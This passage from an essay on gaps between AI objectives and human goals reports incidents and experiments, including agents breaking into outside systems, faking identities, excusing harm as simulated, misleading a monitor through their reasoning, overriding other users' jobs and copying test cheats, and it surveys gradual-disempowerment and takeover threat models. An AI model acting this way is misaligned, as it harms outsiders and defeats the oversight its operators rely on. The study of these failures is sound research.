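Researchers can also keep the formulation fixed and change the model. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent, and Sonnet 5 in 12 per cent. The exact rates mean little, because the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour and because a model that called its surroundings fake was correct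 in this case. But the models all faced the same task, so the task can't easily explain such a large difference between them.

Unsanctioned actions can also occur without a false statement about internet access. In tests that same July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI traced most of these actions to a single sustained effort by one agent, so the nine runs weren't independent incidents.

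OpenAI's agents had even less excuse, because their instructions ruled out other methods and they didn't mistake Hugging Face for a simulation. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One called it "outside intended scope" but continued on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few showed more restraint, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and none of the agents tried to alert a human.

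Both the task formulation and the models' judgement contributed to the incidents, in proportions that varied from case to case. The formulation gave agents false or impossible tasks and put real organisations within their reach, and the models' judgement failed when it was the last safeguard. Anthropic's evidence for this comes from assessing its own products, but the conclusion is less favourable to them than the one it published in July. Anthropic has also given METR wide access to investigate the same incidents.

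Judgement and formulation are not entirely separate, because a model gets its judgement from training, which has a formulation too. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place on mock websites, where reckless actions harm no one. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by reasoning, correctly, that the setting was fake. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. It found no definite cause, however, and the behaviour became less common as training went on, so training was not obviously rewarding it.

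Biased reasoning can also mislead the people and systems that supervise a model. An automated monitor that could read Mythos 5's stated reasoning during the incident flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

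Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic made a decision similar to OpenAI's about GPT-4o. Anthropic had trained two versions. One had practised on deliberately impossible tasks, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure and stopping. The other had skipped these tasks and had also been penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic expected users to agree and released it. The company now calls leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a partly trained Mythos 5 with more tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

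## Whether many local gaps could add up to a catastrophe

The failures described so far were local, and in most cases somebody noticed and changed something. Several researchers argue that enough gaps of this kind, spread across a society, could still leave people unable to steer it. Their accounts differ, but they share most of this argument:

1. More and more decisions pass to systems that optimise measurable targets.
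2. Those targets depart from what people care about.
3. The systems reshape the institutions that would notice the departure and correct it.
4. Competition punishes anyone who holds back.
5. Correction therefore comes too late.

Organisations are clearly delegating more, and the hospital software and social media feeds show that targets can differ from what people want. Experiments partly support the claims about institutions and competition. The conclusion about timing is based on extrapolation, because nobody has yet seen a whole society fail to correct its AI systems. A catastrophe also requires severe and permanent damage, which the list leaves out, and societies have recovered many times after correcting problems late.

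### Four accounts of a slow failure

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, described one version in *What failure looks like* (2019). Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error helps much less in working out whether Bob should vote for her, because nobody can quickly measure whether she would make his society better. Machine learning therefore improves persuasion faster than judgement.

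The same goes for institutions. A police force that aims for few complaints and a public sense of security might start by preventing crime and end by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Christiano expects that people would at first spot such problems and fix them with better proxies and ad hoc rules. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated for unaided people, so they would hand the work to systems that also learn by trial and error and need something easy to measure. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, since for a while they really would be getting richer.

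Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible, starting with harms for which no one in particular is responsible. In one of their stories, companies adopt software that does managers' jobs, and the most automated companies outcompete the rest. These companies prefer to trade with one another because they all work at the same speed. Mining, construction, freight and manufacturing firms eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from human workers or customers. It supplies cheap goods, so few people want to stop it, and by the time it is using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on it too heavily to switch it off. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees.

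Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. In her illustration, set in 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. She compares the process to climate change, where no single emission does much harm.

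*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't run without people. The second reason is less visible. Around 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did this work, institutions would have less reason to keep people well fed, educated or free.

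In this account, the economy as a whole could drift away from human needs without any collapse, even if every AI system followed its own specification. People might stay comfortable but lose their influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food.

### How this differs from a takeover

In the more familiar scenario, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", a single very capable system pursues the wrong goal. The standard illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips and kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful atoms. The remedy there is to give that system a better goal or keep it contained, but making each system obey its operator isn't enough when the fault lies in how thousands of them interact.

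*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. It concludes that much of the work of managing the risk would have to happen after AI is developed, in how societies adopt it and whether they meet the needs of people who lose their jobs.

A slow failure could also lead to a sudden one. In the second half of his 2019 post, Christiano argues that training may produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake, because being useful and looking harmless are good ways to gain influence. Such systems might behave well until society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many failures at once. An automated army might then fail to carry out a general's order. The automated states that Kulveit and colleagues describe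 raise a similar problem, because a government that no longer needs human soldiers also loses the people who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

In November 2026 Christiano gave a much more urgent warning, telling an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the American military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies continued as fast as they could. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

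Christiano is well placed to judge, since he heads the Alignment Research Center, used to run the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Still, these figures are his personal estimates, and they concern a different path from the one in his 2019 post. That post imagined AI spreading through the economy, which he wrote then was less likely the faster AI improved. His warning is therefore not evidence that a slow failure has begun, and if he is right about the timing, there may not be time for one. But he relies on a similar claim about correction. He told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

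### Are people handing over decisions?

AI systems are doing more of the work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that by the end of 2026 Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code would write over a fifth of the changes published on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

AI can write a fifth of the code without deciding a fifth of what the code should do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can make use of it, and because people are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect much human work to become supervising AI. Their claim is mainly about adoption, so fast progress in the models doesn't by itself refute it.

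The history of wages also seems to support them. Labour's share of American output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complicated ones, which AI may also be able to do. In a simple model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A few years of rising wages therefore wouldn't count against their view, which makes it hard to test before any collapse.

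If it is true that firms which keep humans in the loop become uncompetitive, caution will delay the handover of decisions to machines more in hospitals and power stations than in advertising. The argument for catastrophe requires only that machines take over the decisions that keep institutions dependent on people, and there is little evidence of this so far.

### Agents that serve one person each

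It is well established that a target can depart from what people want, but less clear whether this matters at the scale of a society. Companies have chased profit, which is also a proxy, for centuries. Christiano concedes that for some time the slow failure would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues add that the overall outcome can be bad even if every system does what its own user asks. Paliskara and colleagues ran a small-scale test of something close to this.

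They put AI agents in settings where several people wanted a share of something limited. In one, between four and sixteen researchers each asked for a set of jobs to run overnight, on a computing budget too small for all of them. In another, four programmers wanted their fixes merged into a shared codebase before a release. In a third, patients with urgent problems rang a fully booked clinic, which had to move a routine appointment to fit each one in. Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator, a single agent acting for everyone, with a team in which each person had an agent of their own and the agents could send messages. Then they tried to fix the team. For the model Claude Opus 5, the results as a share of the best possible outcome were:

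| Shared resource | One coordinator | One agent per person | One agent per person, after the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than the coordinator in groups of four or eight |
| Merging code before a release | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

The separate agents did worse in every setting, mostly for reasons other than conflict with each other. In the computing test, many never acted. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the clinic, agents often sent urgent patients away with advice or a later date when they could have moved someone else's routine appointment. In a fourth setting, where agents placed group food orders and bookings, the agent that completed the order had usually been sent the crucial request but often hadn't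 seen it yet.

In the computing test, agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A designer who chose agents only by the group's score would therefore create another gap by favouring those that override other users.

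The fixes were simple. In the computing test, a lead agent told everyone to put the most valuable jobs first. In the clinic, extra instructions required agents to book urgent patients for the same day. For the group orders, software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs, whereas rerunning them without it fixed 45.5 per cent. This counts against the argument for catastrophe, because the problem went away once someone with authority over the whole setting diagnosed it. Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may be no such person where agents meet by chance. That is true of many markets, but a booking site or a code host can usually set rules for its users.

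### Would anyone still notice?

Institutions keep one another in check. States regulate companies, voters replace governments, and journalists expose the failings of companies and governments. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why these checks might not be enough.

Influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Relying on one institution to repair another can also leave people more exposed. If AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depends on their work or taxes. Governments that can rely on oil money instead of taxes already tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Each institution also has its own reasons to adopt AI, so they may all weaken together.

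Tobacco and oil show that money can weaken accountability, but neither is a case of an AI system disabling its overseers. The closest cases are small. OpenAI judged its flattering chatbot partly by the same kind of ratings that had helped train it, and Facebook was reluctant to reduce harm when doing so would lower its engagement metric. Critch and Russell imagine a further step, in which outside auditors examine a harmful company and find nothing, because its testing system is too opaque to interpret and no law requires it to be interpretable.

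Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how a faulty check can mislead a whole group. AI agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Their instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test, and they could report the fault instead. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work, which marked anything that passed the tests as accepted. The rates below come from separate experiments on one OpenAI model.

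| What the agents saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who saw them still cheated, perhaps because the record showed them the only method that passed. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so catching a violation did not fully undo the effect of showing it.

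Prevention worked much better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds without warnings, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted them.

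As evidence about society, the experiments are less alarming than the figure of 94 per cent suggests. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. A population of mixed models would presumably include some agents that report faulty tests, and Vaid's results suggest that a few such agents can make a large difference.

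People have also corrected bad metrics many times. The makers of the hospital software helped to find a better target, OpenAI withdrew its chatbot update, and European regulators fined Google. Critch and Russell recount that in the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many firms wiped over a trillion dollars off American shares in minutes, and people then stepped in and reversed the damage. Regulators also deal with harms that no individual could detect. For example, governments have food tested for lead because it builds up in the body, even when the amount in one meal is too small to taste.

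In each of these cases, the people who corrected the problem could see something besides the metric and had the power to act. Critch and Russell wanted algorithms to be scrutinised as food and drugs are, and noted in 2023 that the United States had no agency for this. The record is good evidence that correction is possible while outsiders have both that independent view and the power to act. It provides little evidence about what would happen if they lost them, which is the situation the argument is about.

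### Does competition punish restraint?

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. They told the models to stay truthful and had them write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for American candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Another language model played 20 audience members, each of whom read two messages, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama on the messages that the majority preferred, and in one version of the method also trained them to predict the audience's comments.

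The table gives the results for that version. The first column of figures shows how far each trained model's win rate against its untrained counterpart exceeded 50 per cent. The other two show the share of messages that another model judged misleading.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate, in percentage points | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
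| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The best-known result is a 188.6 per cent rise in Qwen's disinformation on the social media task, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The other increases were modest, although a seller who publishes millions of pitches would notice a rise of even a third of a percentage point.

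The sales figures poorly fit El and Zou's description of this as a bargain that trades honesty for success. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by about 0.3 points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, they would explain only a small part of the 5.9-point gain. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers. A company could probably delete the pitches that a checker flagged and keep most of the benefit. The gain seems real, since people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. So there is some evidence that a firm will lose customers if it refuses to optimise, but much less evidence that it will lose them if it optimises honestly.

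The simulated buyers also never found out whether they had been misled. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. A real buyer could return the case and leave a bad review, and American law prohibits deceptive sales practices. Markets and courts therefore give sellers a reason to consider what happens after the sale. They work less well for political claims, because voters can rarely check them and have no equivalent of returning a product.

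Restraint can put a company at a disadvantage even when its competitors are honest. Anthropic released the version of Claude Mythos 5 that its employees found more usable, and later regretted leaving out training on when to give up. But where regulators require every firm to meet a standard, no firm loses business to a rival by meeting it. Critch and Russell caution that rules that apply in only a few places may just determine where harmful algorithms operate.

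This objection is weakest for rivalry between states, because no regulator stands above them. Christiano predicted in 2019 that countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In 2026 he told Patel that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets, since otherwise another country could steal a powerful system and the companies could no longer risk slowing down. If so, the risk of slowing down depends partly on security, which companies and governments can improve.

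### Would correction come too late?

A good record of individual corrections doesn't settle this question, because harmful targets can still accumulate if companies introduce them faster than others fix them. Suppose regulators, courts and researchers can together fix ten harmful targets a year, and companies introduce eight, so no backlog builds up. If adoption doubles and companies introduce 16, the backlog grows by six a year. After a decade, 60 harmful targets are in use, even though each repair went as well as before. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

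AI could also speed up repairs. If it helped the same people fix 20 targets a year, no backlog would form. Critch and Russell see opportunities for AI to help regulate AI. Christiano worries that such tools would need a measurable target too, and might learn to produce reassuring reports. Much of the disagreement about timing therefore depends on whether automated overseers can be checked against something other than their own scores. The hospital case suggests how to do this, because the researchers tested cost predictions against blood tests and diagnoses. It is harder to see what could provide a similar check on a system that advises a government on which laws to pass.

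Kasirzadeh's hypothesis allows for local recoveries while overall fragility rises. This makes it compatible with everything people have fixed so far, but also difficult to refute. To support it, someone would have to show that societies become less able to absorb shocks after each recovery, and that AI is the reason. Her scenario describes how this might happen but does not measure whether it is happening.

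*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose control. That is doubtful if the loss of control involves a breakdown, because advanced chips depend on specialised factories, long supply chains and investors who expect a return. A collapsing economy might stop making them, which would slow AI progress just as the danger grew. This objection is stronger against Kasirzadeh's scenario than against one in which people lose influence while the economy thrives.

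How bad a late correction would be depends on how far the things nobody measured can decline, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete objectives, and on how much harm switching the systems off would cause. In the best ending that Critch and Russell offer for their production web, people shut it down, but this causes decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. The makers of the hospital software could change what it predicted while doctors went on treating patients. A society that got its food and electricity from the systems it wanted to correct could not keep supplying them during the correction unless it had kept another way of getting them.

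## What an analyst should examine

Regulators, auditors, journalists and companies' own staff can't investigate every system that optimises something, and most need little attention. The gap hardly matters for a machine that reads handwritten postcodes, even if it sorts millions of letters a day. An analyst can check five features that distinguish systems that deserve scrutiny from ones like this, before learning anything about the algorithm.

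| Feature | Postcode reader | Video feed | System that checks benefit claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large scale | Millions of letters | Millions of viewers | Everyone who claims |
| Repeated decisions | Each letter is a separate case | Dozens a day for the same viewer | Every payment and review |
| People who adapt | Hardly anyone changes their handwriting | Viewers form habits, and creators copy what does well | Claimants learn which answers cause trouble, and some stop claiming |
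| Effects that are hard to reverse | A postal worker redirects the letter | Habits and tastes outlast the feed | A stopped payment can lead to debt or eviction |
| No easy exit | The sender can phone instead | Viewers can leave, but their favourite creators may not follow | There is no other benefits office |

Scale is the least informative of the five. If the postcode reader misreads one letter in a thousand, many letters arrive late, but this year's mistakes don't make next year's letters harder to read. In a benefits system, mistakes can make later cases harder to judge. Suppose the system treats a missed appointment as a sign of fraud and stops the payment. The claimant can't pay the phone bill, misses the next call, and now looks more suspicious than before. Such a system would deserve scrutiny even with a few hundred claimants, because they can't take their claims elsewhere. *Hard Choices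 in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) lists economic losses from welfare systems among the harms that AI has already caused.

### Eight questions

The order of these questions matters, because nobody can look for an independent measure of a goal that nobody has named.

| Question | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What social goal did someone translate into a target, and who did it? | At each step of the translation, look for a case that does well on the new quantity and badly on the old one | Records of meetings, rejected targets, the metrics that decide staff bonuses |
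| 2. Which actors and effects fall outside the formulation? | Mark each as modelled, treated as fixed, or missing, and ask whether adding it would change the best action | The specification, complaints, interviews with people who left |
| 3. Does the metric agree with an independent measure? | Take cases with equal scores and compare them on an outcome that training didn't use | Surveys or official records, broken down by group |
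| 4. Does deployment change the data? | Vary the system's outputs at random | Stored predictions, trial results, estimates of performative power |
| 5. What horizon does the system use? | Compare short trials with a group that keeps the old version for a year | The discount factor, the length of trials, holdout results |
| 6. Who else is optimising? | Find out whose income depends on the system's scores, and what they changed after the last update | The behaviour of creators, rivals and advertisers |
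| 7. Does switching the system off restore the earlier state? | Run separate experiments on switching it on and switching it off | Follow-up of people who used to have it |
| 8. Who can contest or stop it? | Lodge an appeal and rehearse a shutdown | Results of appeals, time to shut down, names of those with authority |

### Checking the target

Staff at CarCorp, the car-loan company, took four steps to redefine good leads as people with credit scores above 500. An analyst who tested each step would soon find a borrower with a score of 480 whom some dealer would accept. Finding out who chose the target is harder, because a company's public objective may differ from the one its staff work towards. In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) therefore want platforms to publish the metrics they use to judge their product teams. If a team's bonus depends on how much time users spend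 on the platform this quarter, a public commitment to satisfying users may barely influence what the team builds.

The analyst also has to ask whose goal the system was given. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) separates misalignment into three kinds. The objective may be wrong, people may be unable to check what the system does, or the system may serve some people at the expense of others. Fixing one doesn't guarantee progress on the others. A benefits system could carry out the ministry's goal exactly, with all its code public, and still treat claimants badly.

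Any formulation of a problem leaves out countless things, so the analyst should list only the omissions that would change which action is best. Interviewing current users isn't enough to find them, because people who found the system unbearable have already stopped using it.

An independent measure can be imperfect, but its errors should differ from those of the metric. The study that found racial bias in hospital software compared the actual illnesses of patients with equal cost scores. For feeds, the usual independent measure is a survey, which can reveal dislike that engagement data doesn't show. Moehring and colleagues quote a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

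A survey works best when a random sample of users answer questions about particular items chosen at random, because their opinion of the app in general may reflect its reputation. Asking some of them again the next day would show whether regret comes later. The company should also compare people who answer with people who don't, since annoyed users may ignore the survey. Moehring and colleagues report that combining survey answers with engagement signals can raise users' satisfaction, but a feed that learns to predict good answers may also learn any faults in the survey, so the company should keep at least one survey out of training.

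### Experiments on a running system

The remaining questions about the system's effects need experiments, or something close to them. To find out whether deployment changes the data, a company can vary the system's outputs at random and estimate its own performative power (how far it could change people's behaviour). An outside analyst who can't do this may still learn something from a launch staggered across countries. If creators in each country changed their videos soon after the app arrived there, and not before, the app probably contributed to the change.

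An analyst should check the time horizon in three places: the system's objective, the trials that decide whether to launch a change, and the targets staff have to meet. A long horizon in the objective does little good if the company approves every change after a two-week trial. As a remedy, Moehring and colleagues propose a long-term holdout group, a random set of users who receive no design changes for at least 12 months.

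Suppose a company launches ten changes in a year. In its two-week trial, each change raises use by 1 per cent and lowers the share of satisfied users by 0.3 percentage points. With 20,000 survey answers in each group, the margin of error is about 1 point, so none of the trials detects the fall in satisfaction. In a holdout group that received none of the changes, the share of satisfied users would be about 3 points higher than among everyone else, which a survey of the same size would easily detect. The holdout group can also show whether the gains in use lasted. The trials imply that use has risen by over 10 per cent in total. If everyone else uses the app only 4 per cent more than the holdout group, most of the gain was novelty that wore off.

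Like the feed experiments, a holdout misses effects that reach both groups through creators. To measure those, the company would have to change the ranking for whole language communities, and it would need many communities because any two will differ for other reasons. A holdout also tests only the changes made since it began, so it can't show whether the original design was the problem.

Switching a system off is a separate experiment from switching it on. The two gave different results at X, but the people in each group had chosen different feeds beforehand. A company launching a new feature can avoid this problem by randomly assigning similar users to three groups. One never gets the feature, another keeps it, and a third has it for six months and then loses it. Suppose autoplay adds 10 minutes of watching a day, and three months after losing it, the third group still watches 6 minutes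 a day more than the group that never had it. Removing autoplay would by then have undone less than half of its effect.

### Who can say no

An appeals process may correct individual decisions without changing the rule behind them. An analyst can check by taking ten successful appeals and finding out, in each case, what happened to the next person with the same facts. If the system refused those people too, the appeals have not changed the rule.

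Stopping a system is harder to test, and the best evidence is a rehearsal. It should show who can give the order, how long the shutdown takes, and what does the system's work afterwards. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) suggests asking similar questions about BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, including which outputs would make its designers take it offline and who has a veto. Formal rights can be of little use to the people who need them most. LaCroix observes that in predictive policing, the most affected communities have the least access to ways of correcting the model.

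### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* proposes a document for recording the answers. A Reward Report has six sections, and the organisation that runs the system updates it for as long as the system is in use. It suits any system that people retrain or adjust in response to results, whether or not engineers would call it reinforcement learning. A short one for the hypothetical video app, with invented entries, might look like this:

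| Section | What it covers | Entry for the video app |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, dates, contacts | Recommendations team. Version 1, in use from 1 March. |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, why a learning system suits it, metrics in the reward, metrics kept outside it for oversight, known failures | Goal: viewers are glad they watched. A fixed list can't suit everyone. Reward: minutes watched in a day. Oversight: average rating out of 10. Known failure: long videos that people regret. |
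| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, who has a stake, explanations, appeals | It takes over the viewer's choice of the next video. Creators depend on it for income. Viewers can turn off autoplay, and creators can appeal to a member of staff. |
| Implementation | How the reward, measurements, data and algorithm work, and what the model leaves out | It observes watching and skipping, and retrains daily. It treats tastes and the supply of videos as fixed. |
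| Evaluation | Tests before and after launch, how far to trust them, required standards | Stored records, then a two-week trial. Neither can detect a change in what creators make. One per cent of viewers keep the old feed for a year. |
| System maintenance | Dates of reviews, events that trigger an extra one, a log of changes | Review every three months, or if the average rating falls by half a point. |

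A Reward Report differs from earlier kinds of documentation chiefly in its log of changes. Model cards, for example, describe a trained model and its performance. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a series of model cards wouldn't be enough, because they don't record why the designers chose to use a learning system, what they expected from it, or what evidence would change their minds.

Suppose that by 1 June watch time has risen by 9 per cent and the average rating has fallen from 6.8 to 6.1. The fall triggers a review, and the team adds ratings to the reward:

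reward = minutes watched + w × rating

Video A, which holds the viewer for 10 minutes and earns a rating of 8, now scores 10 + 8w, where w is the weight on ratings. Video B, with 14 minutes and a rating of 4, scores 14 + 4w. The app plays A whenever w is above 1. The team sets w at 1.5, which gives A 22 and B 20, and logs who chose that number and why. Since ratings are now part of the reward, they no longer provide an independent check. The team starts a new survey that asks viewers the next day whether they are glad they opened the app, and keeps the answers out of training.

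The 2022 paper includes fuller examples of Reward Reports for BlenderBot 3, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic control project. In the policy paper that accompanied the idea, Gilbert and colleagues hoped that trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups would use the reports. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recommends them as a way to connect overall results with particular design decisions. The examples show what a Reward Report would contain, but they aren't evidence that writing one changes how a company behaves.

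### Better Feeds and the Digital Services Act

*Better Feeds* comes from 16 researchers and former industry staff convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington. Its proposals cover less than a Reward Report but would require more evidence. Platforms would have to publish their inputs and weights, and how they measure long-term value to users. They would offer a choice of feeds, with at least one designed for long-term value, and make that kind the default for children. They would also run holdout experiments continuously, publish the results and let an independent auditor check them.

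The group doesn't want legislators to force platforms back to chronological feeds, which reward constant posting. It also doesn't object to personalisation, since a feed can adapt to someone's stated preferences without maximising clicks. The weak point is that each platform would define "long-term value" for itself. A company could choose the share of users still active after a year, and a habit-forming feed would score well on that measure.

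| | Reward Report | *Better Feeds* | Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any that people update in response to results | Recommender systems | Services with over 45 million users in the EU |
| Main task | Record the objective, assumptions and changes | Disclose the design, offer choices, measure effects over a year | Assess systemic risks and reduce them |
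| Outside check | Anyone with a stake who can read it | Independent audit of experiments | Independent audit and the European Commission |
| Legal force | Voluntary | A proposal | Law, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover |

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some of this work. Very large platforms must assess how the design of their recommender systems influences systemic risks (Article 34), and they must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks (Article 35).

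*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok met these duties in its 2025 risk assessment. TikTok accepts that seeing many similar videos can harm people's well-being even when every video follows its rules. It uses what it calls dispersion models to break up runs of similar videos, but it doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows. To support its rating of the remaining risk as "medium", it cites removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so those figures don't show whether it works. TikTok also measures its tools for users by how many people adopt them, rather than by what happens to those people afterwards. Better evidence would be the number of similar videos viewers receive in a row with dispersion on and off.

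### Enforcement and court rulings in 2026

In February, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised feed (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It thought TikTok's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss, and that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

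Frequent visits to an app are an ambiguous sign. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, opening the app is a deliberate choice, so frequent visits would suggest that users value it. The Commission treats them as a possible symptom of compulsion. An analyst can't tell from visit counts which interpretation is right, and would have to ask users whether they had meant to open the app.

In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", but considers the legal basis contestable. On 6 November the Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed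 in breach*, about feeds that keep showing people videos on subjects such as sadness or body image because they watched earlier ones. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). All three findings are preliminary, so they show what the Commission expects from a risk assessment but don't establish that either company broke the law.

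American legislatures have less freedom, because the First Amendment protects companies' speech. Moehring and colleagues describe an appeals court ruling that California probably couldn't force platforms to disclose their moderation policies on subjects such as hate speech. In late 2024, however, a federal district court let California restrict algorithmic feeds for children. The judge distinguished parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view from functional parts, such as those that optimise for time spent. If higher courts accept this distinction, an objective may be easier to regulate than the content it promotes. A 2024 Minnesota law also requires platforms to disclose any product experiment on more than 1,000 users, including its negative effects.

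Juries can also judge a design. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by making their services addictive, and a judge refused to overturn the verdict in June 2026 (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026; ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The $6 million at stake (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*) is trivial for these companies, but hundreds of similar lawsuits are pending. The verdict is limited evidence about the gap because it concerns one person and doesn't measure what the same design does to the average user.

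### Three objections

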